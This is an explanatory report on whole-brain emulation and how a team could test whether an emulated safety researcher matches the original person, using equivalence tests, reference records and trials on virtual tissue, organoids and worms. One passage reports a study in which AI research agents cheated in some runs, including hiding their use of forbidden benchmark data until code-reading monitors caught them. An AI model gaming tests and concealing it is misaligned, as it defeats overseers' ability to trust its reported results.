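# Testing whether a brain emulation is faithful enough to trust with research

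## What a brain emulation is and why it would need testing

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Making one would involve scanning the brain in enough detail to copy its parts, then running the copy on a computer. The copy is meant to behave like the original person because the same processes occur inside it. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like to, because an emulated researcher could work on AI safety faster than the living person, and in several copies at once. That only helps if the emulation keeps the person's competence and values, which would need to be tested.

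### From neurons to a running model

Most of the brain's computing happens in neurons, cells that send electrical signals to one another. A neuron adds up the input from other neurons, and if the total pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a short pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. The fibre usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a tiny gap that the signal crosses in chemical form. Receptor proteins on the far side bind the chemicals, making the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and, according to MIT's McGovern Institute, more than 100 trillion connections between them. Learning changes those connections, so they account for much of the difference between one person's brain and another's.

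A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as two neurons fused into one or a fibre that stops halfway. The map of an adult fruit fly's brain, finished in 2024, has 139,255 neurons, and hundreds of scientists and volunteers helped correct it. As the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explained in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), such a map shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they make. It doesn't show how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or what happens when a neuromodulator (a chemical that alters how many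 cells respond at once) spreads through the brain.

Emulating a brain takes three steps: scanning, functionalization and running the model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2026, gives useful but rough numbers for all three. Its author worked out many of them with help from the language model Claude.

The scan has to capture which neurons in this particular brain connect, through what kind of synapse and how strongly. Telling synapses apart takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The useful information comes to about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes), at roughly 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. Software would have to extract it from some 10²¹ bytes of raw images.

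*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong dialogue from November 2023, discusses whether a scan of shapes alone would be enough for a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The other participants included Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Davidad argued that a scan can leave out most of a cell's machinery other than its membranes and synapses. People react quickly, he reasoned, so single neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to drift further than across a synapse. He concluded that everything else must be electrical, and that the processing must depend on membranes and synapses because voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes.

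A brain emulation can't leave out the proteins in neurons' membranes, because they control how a neuron turns chemical input into spikes. Davidad thought there were at least dozens of importantly different kinds and gave about a 70% chance that they would block the plan. Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. Expansion microscopy, the alternative, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. It also lets researchers stain for particular proteins, up to about 20 over repeated rounds of staining.

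A commenter under the dialogue raised an objection that seems serious for anyone who wants an emulation to do research. The speed argument covers three-second reactions, but most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may need slower changes in the synapses.

Functionalization means turning the static scan into a running model by supplying the rules and parameters of each cell and synapse. The hard part is capturing the slower changes. The biophysics of how a neuron responds to its input over milliseconds is well established. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over seconds, change more durably over minutes and hours, and grow or disappear over days and weeks. The processes by which cells and synapses change with experience are called learning rules, or plasticity, and the slower the process, the less is known about it. A model without learning rules is called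 a frozen emulation, and it cannot form lasting memories.

Even the faster rules need parameters that a scan may not supply. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, describes how modellers tune parameters until the model reproduces recordings from living tissue. Without recordings, they have to infer the parameters from structure, which leaves many of them undetermined. No one can record every neuron in a human brain, so the builders of a human emulation would probably need some gap-filling, which means using machine learning to supply the parts that the scan and known biology did not determine. Thiergart suggested something like this in 2023 for sparsely sampled tissue. It's a sensible shortcut, but it makes part of the model a guess based on other brains.

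Running the model means updating every neuron about 10,000 times a second, delivering spikes between neurons, and giving the brain a body and surroundings to act in. The main constraint is memory, since the state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. The memo's estimate is that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (high-end AI chips), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. Existing work is far behind this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real-time speed, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan.

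### Emulation and imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the 2008 roadmap in calling a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would pick up the writer's style and opinions and could be quite convincing. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely make something up, because the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

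The difference between an imitation and an emulation matters for trust because safety research often involves situations nobody has met before. An imitation may behave like the original on the kind of material it learned from, but there is little reason to expect it to do so elsewhere. If an emulation shares the original's inner workings, there is at least some reason to expect it to keep behaving like the original in a new situation.

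One in-between case, discussed by the participants in the 2023 dialogue, is a large network trained to predict brain activity instead of words. Thiergart worried that training might produce a system that has similar inputs and outputs to a brain but works differently inside and behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Stanford has since announced a broadly similar project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Imaging of this sort cannot pick out single neurons, let alone one person's synapses, although the name "digital twin" suggests a copy of somebody.

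A model called an emulation may still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that modellers have to measure. Faithfulness, here called fidelity, is how closely the emulation corresponds to the original on stated measures.

### Why the scan would destroy the brain

Researchers will probably never be able to measure fidelity in the obvious way, by giving the person and the copy the same problems in separate rooms, because every known route to a sufficiently detailed scan requires a dead brain. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres in a living person, which is thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy, which images living tissue with a laser, resolves about one micrometre but reaches only a millimetre deep. X-ray methods could make slicing unnecessary, but they still need chemically fixed tissue. A proposed method that tags neurons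 with DNA barcodes and reads out their connections by sequencing also requires dissection. According to the memo, even a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't find a gentler method, since petabytes of data would have to leave a living brain through some physical channel, and no known channel could carry that much without damaging the tissue.

So the emulation has to be compared with a reference record of tests, recordings and past decisions collected from the original before the scan. If someone thinks of a better test a year later, the original will no longer be there to take it. Nor can a team scan the tissue again if it finds that it failed to stain for an important protein, which is one reason to practise on many mice before attempting a person. The emulation can take as many tests as anyone likes, because its operators can restart it from a saved state (a stored snapshot) any number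 of times.

### The case for emulated safety researchers

The organiser of the 2023 dialogue, who posts as jacobjacob, made the case for emulation in its introduction. People who want advanced AI to go well tend to think they must either slow AI down or speed up alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Emulation seemed to offer a third option, running copies of existing alignment researchers at faster speeds. OpenAI had a similar plan at the time, called Superalignment, to build an automated alignment scientist. But jacobjacob argued that a copy of a human might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

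Part of the reason is that people have a rough idea of how human minds work and can often see when something is badly wrong with one. The fear in the dialogue was of a "humanish" system, one that looks and behaves like a person but works differently underneath. A copy constrained by a real brain's structure should be less prone to this than a network trained on words. Thiergart added that the argument holds in proportion to how faithful the emulation is, so relying on it requires evidence of fidelity.

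As of 2026, no one has emulated a human or mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped down to the synapse were about a cubic millimetre each, and that people had fully proofread only 104 neurons in the human piece. A model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025, but its builders used general databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*). Models of worms and flies reproduce a few behaviours, but Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

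In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, who led the 2025 survey, guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first models to be generic, built from data pooled across many brains. A generic human emulation would be no use for this purpose, because there would be no trusted person for it to resemble.

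The memo predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) will come first, probably within five to ten years. Emulation would lag behind it, even with AGI's help. Working out the rules for neurons would take 3 to 12 months, because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Checking the method on mice and scanning the human would each take another 2 to 4 months. Most of this has to happen in sequence. The whole process would take six months on a very optimistic estimate, but more than a year is realistic.

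By then AI would be doing much of the research anyway. It already does some. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and refined them against benchmarks. The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

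By the memo's figures, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 2,000 to 10,000 times as much as an hour of one of these agents. Nobody would pay that for labour alone, and the speed-up is also disappointing, at no more than five times human pace. The remaining argument for emulation is trust, which the same study gives some support. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that hid their use of forbidden benchmark data. They could catch it because they had fixed rules and monitors that read the code. They chose these problems partly because a benchmark can settle whether a fix works. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark, and flawed human judgement could let an AI's errors through. If an emulated researcher is worth its price anywhere, it is on that kind of work, where the people relying on the answer cannot easily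 check it.

### Three separate questions

"Can we trust the emulation?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the emulation can do the work. It might lose memories, reason badly or break down after an hour. The memo's author thinks it quite possible that the procedure would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Failures that severe would at least be easy to notice.

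Another question is whether the emulation wants what the original wanted. Suppose a researcher is known for rechecking results that look too good, mostly because she dreads being wrong in public. Her emulation has all her knowledge and solves the same problems, but a small error in how the model handles some neuromodulator has weakened that dread. The emulation would do as well as she did on any exam, but it would occasionally let through a result that she would have caught, and nobody reading its work would know. A motivational distortion is a change like this in what the emulation wants, or how strongly it wants it, that leaves its knowledge and reasoning largely intact. This is the failure that most undermines the case for emulation, because motives were the whole reason for preferring a human copy.

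The original person must also have been trustworthy. Comparing the copy with the original cannot show this, since a perfect copy of a dishonest or reckless person is dishonest or reckless too. The evidence has to come from the person's life and from any vetting done before the scan. Even a good record is limited evidence, because no human being has ever lived as software that other people can pause, copy and restart, and someone who is decent in ordinary life may not remain so under those conditions. The memo also expresses doubts about this.

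Testing an emulation's abilities and motives does not require knowing whether it would be conscious or the same person as the original. This report leaves both questions open, though they matter a great deal for how people ought to treat an emulation.

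## How close the copy must be, and how to measure the difference

No emulation will match its original exactly, and it doesn't have to, because people themselves vary from one day to the next. Anyone who wants to rely on an emulation has to decide how large a difference they can accept, and then show that the actual difference is smaller.

### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided success into nine levels.

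| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A combination of the two that gives every object in the scan a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with the basic activity of its species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
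| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but no particular person's |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of the original's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to do all the tasks of some human job; at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell which of the two is answering |
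| 6b | Mind emulation | Consciousness of the kind the original had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom mostly stopped at the individual emulation because they considered the last three levels poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They also thought it unclear how far success at the lower levels would lead to success at the higher ones.

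Research work needs an individual emulation that also fits the role. Role-fit alone means only that the emulation does the job well, which a generic model resembling nobody might also manage. Being an individual emulation isn't enough either, because the copy only has to be more like the original than other people are. Suppose twenty tests each have a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning that about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of the average. Two unrelated people will typically differ by about 14 points on each test. A copy that was 6 points off on all twenty would still be much closer to the original than almost anyone else would be. But a 6-point drop is enough to take someone from the top 2% to about the top 7%, and many research jobs depend on that difference.

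A copy could also keep "most memories and skills" and still lose the ones that matter. Testing whether it can fool people who know the original wouldn't help much, because friends would listen for her stories and her manner of speaking. They probably wouldn't notice distorted motivation, such as a weaker dread of being wrong.

The criterion for a species-generic emulation includes learning, but the criterion for an individual one doesn't repeat it. A frozen emulation might therefore satisfy the wording of the individual criterion while being unable to remember yesterday's experiment. Zanichelli and colleagues avoid this by using separate scales for personality, behaviour in unfamiliar situations and how long learning lasts (seconds, days or years). An emulated researcher would need learning to last at least days, and would need to cope with unfamiliar situations all the time. But these scales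 are defined in words rather than measurements. The top of the personality scale is a "complete profile", with no rule for deciding when a profile is complete, and they list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

### Fidelity as a matching profile

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) is the most direct attempt to fill this gap. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, and they assume that emulation will eventually work. They focus on how engineers should spend a limited budget. A model that updates its neurons in smaller time steps is more accurate, but halving the step typically doubles the computation. Engineers can save money by using larger time steps, dividing each neuron into fewer compartments, or storing each synapse's strength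 in fewer bits. Nobody knows in advance which of these savings are harmless, and small errors may do more damage in combination than separately. So engineers need tests that show how much each saving harms the emulated person.

To measure fidelity, Linssen and Koene would give the person a large battery of standardised tests, record the profile of scores, and look for the same profile in the emulation. The tests would cover network activity as well as memory, language, planning, social understanding, private memories and the person's field of expertise.

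An unexplained improvement in an emulation's score is as much a warning as an unexplained loss, even if the only goal is good research. If the original researcher had dyslexia, her emulation should have it too. If the emulation reads with ease, something in the model must differ from her brain, and nobody knows what else that difference has changed.

The tests also need to be checked for reliability and validity. A reliable test gives consistent results regardless of who gives it, on which day, or in which version. One way to check this is to compare scores on two halves of the test. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, so its results should agree with those of other tests of the same thing and predict performance outside the testing room. With an emulation, a team can also rerun the same model with a different time step or numerical precision and see whether the scores change.

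Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed battery of tests, and that it isn't clear which existing tests are necessary, which overlap, or what scores would be good enough. This is partly because people want emulations for different purposes. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) makes the success criteria depend on the goal. The goal there is medical, and a patient would want to keep a subjective sense of self as well as the ability to think. Someone hiring an emulated researcher could leave open whether the sense of self was preserved, but would care a great deal about the researcher's judgement.

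The battery needs repeating, because an emulation may change soon after the upload as well as slowly over years. Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded would itself change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, since it is such a radical change. They suggest giving the first battery directly after the upload, under controlled conditions, so that the results reflect the new hardware rather than the person's reaction to it. That makes sense for checking the copying, but it can be unfair to a good copy. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a new emulation may need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body, and early clumsiness would spoil any test of reaction time. More importantly, an employer gets the emulation after it has reacted to being an emulation, so early results don't show whether the researcher at work a month later is still faithful to the original.

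In Linssen and Koene's view, an emulation that fails a comprehensive battery of tests has something wrong with it, but one that passes may still differ from the original in ways the tests didn't sample. They also leave open how to decide whether two profiles match, which is a statistical question with a fairly well-established answer.

### Why "no significant difference" is the wrong test

A non-significant difference between the two sets of scores doesn't show that they are the same, though it is a common mistake to think so. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. If the data wouldn't be surprising, the true difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect a real one. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no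 effect", and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an invented example of how this can go wrong. Researchers tire out one group by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this didn't affect their mood. With 15 people in each group, average mood is 4.55 in the tired group and 4.87 in the other. The difference of 0.32 is not significant (p = 0.42), so the researchers report that mood did not differ. If they had tested 200 people in each group and found the same averages and spreads, the same difference would have been significant (p = 0.003).

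If this method were applied to an emulation, a copy that passed on sparse data would fail on good data. A team that wanted its emulation to pass would therefore have a reason to test it as little as possible.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The team first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest difference from the original that it will accept. It then runs two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data can rule out that the emulation is worse than the original by the margin or more, and the other asks whether they can rule out that it is better by that much. The team may claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, usually with a 5% risk of error in each. The same rule has a simpler form: the 90% confidence interval around the observed difference must lie entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because each end has a 5% risk.)

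In the mood example, suppose a difference of half a point is the smallest that matters. With 15 people per group, the interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. It includes both zero and differences well beyond half a point, so the study can't show whether the groups differ or whether any difference is large enough to matter. With 200 per group, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. It excludes both zero and half a point, so the researchers can conclude that the effect is real but too small to matter.

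If theory and practical needs don't suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This is reasonable for a psychologist with limited resources, but it would be a bad rule here, because the less anyone had tested the original, the more the copy would be allowed to differ from her. The margin has to be based on the job the emulation will do.

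A one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, checks only that something new isn't noticeably worse than what it replaces. Drug trials use it, and it would be enough to find out only whether the emulation could do the work. A test of fidelity should have two sides, for the same reason that the dyslexia should carry over.

### The original's own variation

Even a perfect emulation would not always give the same answers as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, meaning tiny initial differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original might equally well have behaved. For test scores, the corresponding baseline is how much the original's scores vary from day to day.

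Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A reasoning test has a standard deviation of 10 across people and a retest reliability of 0.85. Retest reliability is the correlation between a group's scores on a test and the same people's scores on retaking it. A value of 0.85 implies that about 85% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between people. The other 15% comes from whatever changes between sittings, such as sleep, mood and luck with the questions. The standard deviation of this changeable part is called the standard error of measurement:

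10 × √(1 − 0.85) ≈ 3.9 points

If the original and the emulation each take the test once, each score has a standard error of 3.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the range that covers 95% of cases, so two scores from the same person can differ by about 11 points through chance alone. One sitting each is therefore not enough to reliably detect a smaller difference between the original and the emulation.

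Averaging helps. If the original took the test in *m* sessions and the emulation takes it in *k* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

3.9 × √(1/*m* + 1/*k*)

For 10 sessions and 100 runs, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.1 points, to each side of the observed gap. If the margin is 3 points, the emulation therefore passes only if the observed gap is under about 0.9 points.

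With only 10 sessions on record, this requirement is so strict that a perfect copy would fail about half the time. The next table shows how the failure rate changes with the number of sessions, for 100 runs of the emulation and the same 3-point margin.

| Sessions with the original | Standard error of the difference | Largest observed gap that passes | Chance that a perfect copy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
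| 1 | 3.9 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 40 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 99% |

Running the emulation more times can't make up for having too few recorded sessions with the original. With 10 sessions on record, going from 100 runs to a million would raise the largest acceptable gap from 0.9 points to 1.0, and a perfect copy's chance of passing from 51% to 58%. The remaining uncertainty is about the original, whom nobody can test again after the scan.

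The more tests a perfect copy must pass, the more likely it is to fail at least one. With 20 independent tests and 20 recorded sessions for each, it has only a 6% chance of passing them all. With 40 sessions for each, the chance rises to 78%. A team could allow a few failures, but it would have to decide how many, and on which tests, before seeing the results.

Real tests may well be less stable than this one. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) reviewed studies that gave people the same kinds of test repeatedly over days or weeks. In one study, which covered tasks such as vocabulary, reasoning and memory, the median ratio of variation within a person to variation between people was 0.54 (range 0.28 to 0.78). In another the median was 0.46. If these are ratios of standard deviations, 0.54 corresponds to 5.4 points on the scale above,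 instead of 3.9. With 10 sessions and 100 runs, almost no observed gap would then be small enough to pass. Very short tests can be even less stable. In *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity*, which used half-minute tasks on smartphones, 50% to 70% of the variance in scores came from changes within the same person over time.

Group figures can also be wrong for a particular person. In *Characterizing Performance on a Suite of English-Language NeuroUX Mobile Cognitive Tests*, 393 American adults took each test five times. Most people's scores varied less across sittings than they differed from other people's, but some people's scores varied widely. Published reliabilities usually describe how well a test separates people from one another, which doesn't show how consistently it tracks one person. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples*,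 reliability between people was high on every test, but reliability within a person was poor for a test of visual working memory. So a team needs enough sessions to estimate the spread of the original's scores as well as her average. Ten sessions would estimate that spread with a typical error of about a quarter.

The variation in a person's performance is worth copying too. Vaughan and Birney argue that much of this variation is a real property of the person. They give the example of surgeons and pilots, in whom most people would prefer steady performance. An emulation with the right average but more bad days than the original would be less reliable to work with, and comparing averages would not reveal the difference.

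Comparing group averages would miss even more. In *Development and Validation of the IC3*, which describes a set of online tests for stroke patients, a comparison group took the tests twice, and its average scores were equivalent on every task. But the correlation between individuals' first and second scores was only 0.28 on a reaction-time task and 0.31 on a memory task. If a company scanned a hundred people and showed that the average emulation scored the same as the average original, individual emulations could still be much better or worse than their originals at particular tasks, so each emulation has to match its own original.

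### What the reference record needs

In the stroke-test study, 31 of 94 people switched devices between sessions, which affected their reaction times and caused part of the low correlation. Emulation is a much bigger change than switching devices, because the emulation reacts through a simulated body. The original should therefore take at least some of her tests through the same simulated screen and controls that the emulation will use.

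Practice also complicates the comparison, because the original gets better at the test over her ten sessions and the emulation starts with all of that practice. The team could keep testing her until her scores stop improving, then compare the emulation only with her sessions after that point. The emulation will also remember the questions, and possibly her answers, so it needs new questions of equal difficulty, which the team has to write and try out on other people in advance.

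Some of the record must also be kept from the builders. Zanichelli and colleagues describe testing models on recordings not used to fit them, and the same should apply to a person's scores and decisions. If the builders filled gaps by adjusting the model until it reproduced her past decisions, its match with those decisions is no evidence of fidelity.

The formula above assumes that the emulation's 100 runs are independent, but runs that start from one saved state all begin equally rested and with the same worries. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the changeable variance on the reasoning test comes from the person's state that day, and that this state persists through every run. Averaging 100 runs then reduces only the other half. The standard error of the difference rises from 1.3 points to 3.0, so even an observed difference of zero would not meet the 3-point margin.

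The scan also captures a person on the last day of her life, which is unlikely to be a typical day. Test sessions from her final week would give the team something to compare with that state. The team could also start many copies from the saved state, let each live through a different simulated day or two, and then test them. Together they would show something closer to her ordinary range of moods. But this goes against Linssen and Koene's advice to test at once, because each simulated day gives the emulation more time to react to what has happened to it. A sensible team would probably test both immediately and after the simulated days, and treat a large difference between the results as a finding in itself.

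### How the margin depends on the job

How much an emulation can acceptably differ from the original depends mostly on whether anyone can check its work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, you could read it closely or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and evidence about the process, which a fidelity test provides, matters more as the output becomes harder to judge.

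Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise or lower a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Most empirical science is fuzzier, because people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but further experiments can settle many disputes. In mathematics, people can check the proof. Conceptual research, such as identifying how an AI system might become dangerous or deciding whether the overall argument for its safety holds up, has no such experiments or proofs. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and they never get to see the right answer. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work.

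An emulation can differ more from the original researcher when others can check its work. If it produces a proof and a computer verifies it, it hardly matters whether the emulation is as careful as the original was. Conceptual work requires a much closer match. People accept a colleague's judgement partly because they have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and that evidence applies to an emulation only as far as it resembles the original in the relevant ways.

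Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that the original catches 90 of every 100 flawed results that cross her desk, and her emulation catches 84. If nobody checks after them, 16 flawed results get through instead of 10. If colleagues then catch nine in ten of whatever is left, 1.6 get through instead of 1. Someone who will accept at most one extra flawed result per hundred can allow the emulation to fall 10 points short when colleagues check its work, but only 1 point when they don't. (This assumes that the colleagues do as well on the flaws that got past the emulation, and those may be the subtle ones.)

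Proving the tighter margin requires far more judgments from the original. If the emulation can be run without limit, the formula that Lakens gives for planning equivalence tests shows that a perfect copy would have an 80% chance of meeting the 10-point margin if the original had judged about 77 flawed results before the scan. For the same chance of meeting the 1-point margin, she would have to judge about 7,700, which at one an hour is roughly four years of full-time work.

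Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers could build trustworthy AI assistants for alignment work without major conceptual advances that people can't check. If he is right, less work may need such a tight margin than advocates of emulation suppose. But where people have to trust an emulation's judgement without checking it, they will probably need evidence about its inner workings and motives as well as its test scores.

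## Checking the copying method on artificial networks and small animals

A team can scan a person only once, but it can practise its method beforehand as often as it likes on simulated networks, lab-grown tissue and animals. Copies of these are also easier to check than a copy of a human brain. The team designs the simulated network itself, so it knows what a correct copy should look like. With a small piece of living tissue, it can record the cells at work before slicing them. With an animal, it can choose what that individual learns and then look for the memory in the copy.

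Nobody should try a copying method on a person if it fails on a worm. Success on a worm is much weaker evidence for the method than failure is against it, and how strong that evidence is depends on what the test measured.

### Networks with a known answer

When a model of real tissue gives wrong results, the cause can be very hard to find. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gave the example of a simulation of scanned tissue that disagrees with an experiment done on the same tissue while it was alive. The fault could be in the simulator, the scan or the original recordings, or the tissue could use some kind of signal that nobody thought to scan for. Researchers may be tempted to adjust the parameters until the model fits, but this can hide a bad model, since many different settings can produce the same activity.

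Sandberg suggested removing the uncertainty with a "neural pretty-printer", named after programming tools that change how code is laid out without changing what it does. A team starts with an artificial neural network that performs a known computation. It replaces each unit with a realistic neuron, modelled with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations or something similar. These equations describe how channels in a neuron's membrane open and close to produce a spike. The team then folds the neurons into a three-dimensional tangle like real tissue, simulates what a microscope would record, and tries to recover the original computation from the simulated scan.

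The team can now find out which step causes a failure. If the team skips the fake microscope and uses a perfect description of the tissue, and the reconstruction fails, the problem is in functionalization. If the reconstruction works with the perfect description but not with the scan, the scan is too coarse or too noisy. The team can also build a hundred virtual tissues on the same plan, store a different pattern in each, and check that the method recovers each one. That would be an inexpensive first test of whether the method preserves what is particular to one brain.

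This test is limited because virtual tissue contains only what its designers knew to include. If real neurons also communicate through a chemical the designers left out, a method that ignores it will still get full marks. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing shows only that the method works if real brains are as the tissue's designers believe.

The Carboncopies Foundation is trying to turn the idea into a public competition, the Brain Emulation Challenge. Neuroscience has no reference brain, of any species, whose circuits and their functions are fully understood, so the foundation wants to generate virtual tissue in increasingly sophisticated tiers. Theplan is modelled on ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that let computer vision researchers compare their methods on the same task. According to the foundation's *Meaningful operations in core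 neuronal circuits*, entrants can practise on a few examples whose true structure is public. The scoring is meant to reward preserving both the tissue's cognitive functions and the characteristics of the particular sample.

The Carboncopies Foundation presented the project at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025, but the project was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Its *Challenge Level 1* listed the first level's data as not yet available and showed question marks in place of the number of electrodes and the length of the recordings.

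### Lab-grown human tissue

An organoid is a small clump of human neurons that researchers grow in a dish from stem cells. In the 2023 dialogue, Davidad proposed using organoids to check whether a static scan can predict living activity. An organoid can be thin enough to see through, so a microscope can record its cells as they fire. Researchers would then slice and scan the organoid, build a model from the scan alone, and compare the model's activity with the recording. Because organoids are small and easy to make, a lab could repeat this process many times and improve its staining, scanning and modelling along the way.

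Researchers could make scanning easier still by engineering the cells so that their synapses glow. Davidad was wary of this because the purpose is to rehearse a procedure for ordinary human brains, which won't have engineered cells.

Another participant objected that an organoid offers no "validation test" because it isn't doing anything. Researchers can check whether a worm remembers where it found food, but an organoid just produces electrical activity, and nobody can tell which features of that activity the copy has to get right. For example, almost any network of neurons with feedback will oscillate, so a model that oscillates like the organoid may or may not have captured something important.

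The objection is right about function, but I think organoids can still serve as a test, because a team can set a pass mark for prediction. It could stimulate the organoid in twenty ways before the scan, withhold ten of the responses from the modellers, and require the model to predict those ten about as well as a repeat recording would. Passing would show that the scan contains enough information to set the parameters for a model of real human cells that predicts their behaviour over seconds or minutes, which virtual tissue can't show.

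Successfully emulating an organoid wouldn't show that the method works for a whole brain. Thiergart pointed out that a piece of brain may depend on signals from elsewhere, so that its normal activity never appears in isolation. In 2023, davidad knew of nobody who was trying to emulate an organoid. Researchers mostly treated organoids as stand-ins for a brain, and few people had thought of copying the organoid itself.

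### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades. Emulating it has still been difficult, which suggests that a connectome alone is not enough.

The most complete attempt may be BAAIWorm, a model of the worm's brain and body in a simulated fluid, which reproduces the zigzag path that a worm takes towards food. Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), which reposts a passage from the original paper, describes how its builders modelled 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, using data on the cells' shapes, ion channels, electrical behaviour and connections. This gave the network the right structure but not realistic activity, so they optimised it further. The result is impressive as a model of worms in general, but because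 it needed that extra fitting, the zigzag is poor evidence that a scan alone would be enough.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how well the wiring predicts activity. They used worms whose neurons respond to a focused laser and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on a single neuron and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment with a model built from the connectome and compared the results with their measurements.

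The wiring carried some information, since real responses tended to be larger where the model predicted large ones. But the overall fit was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding any connections that weren't in the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor.

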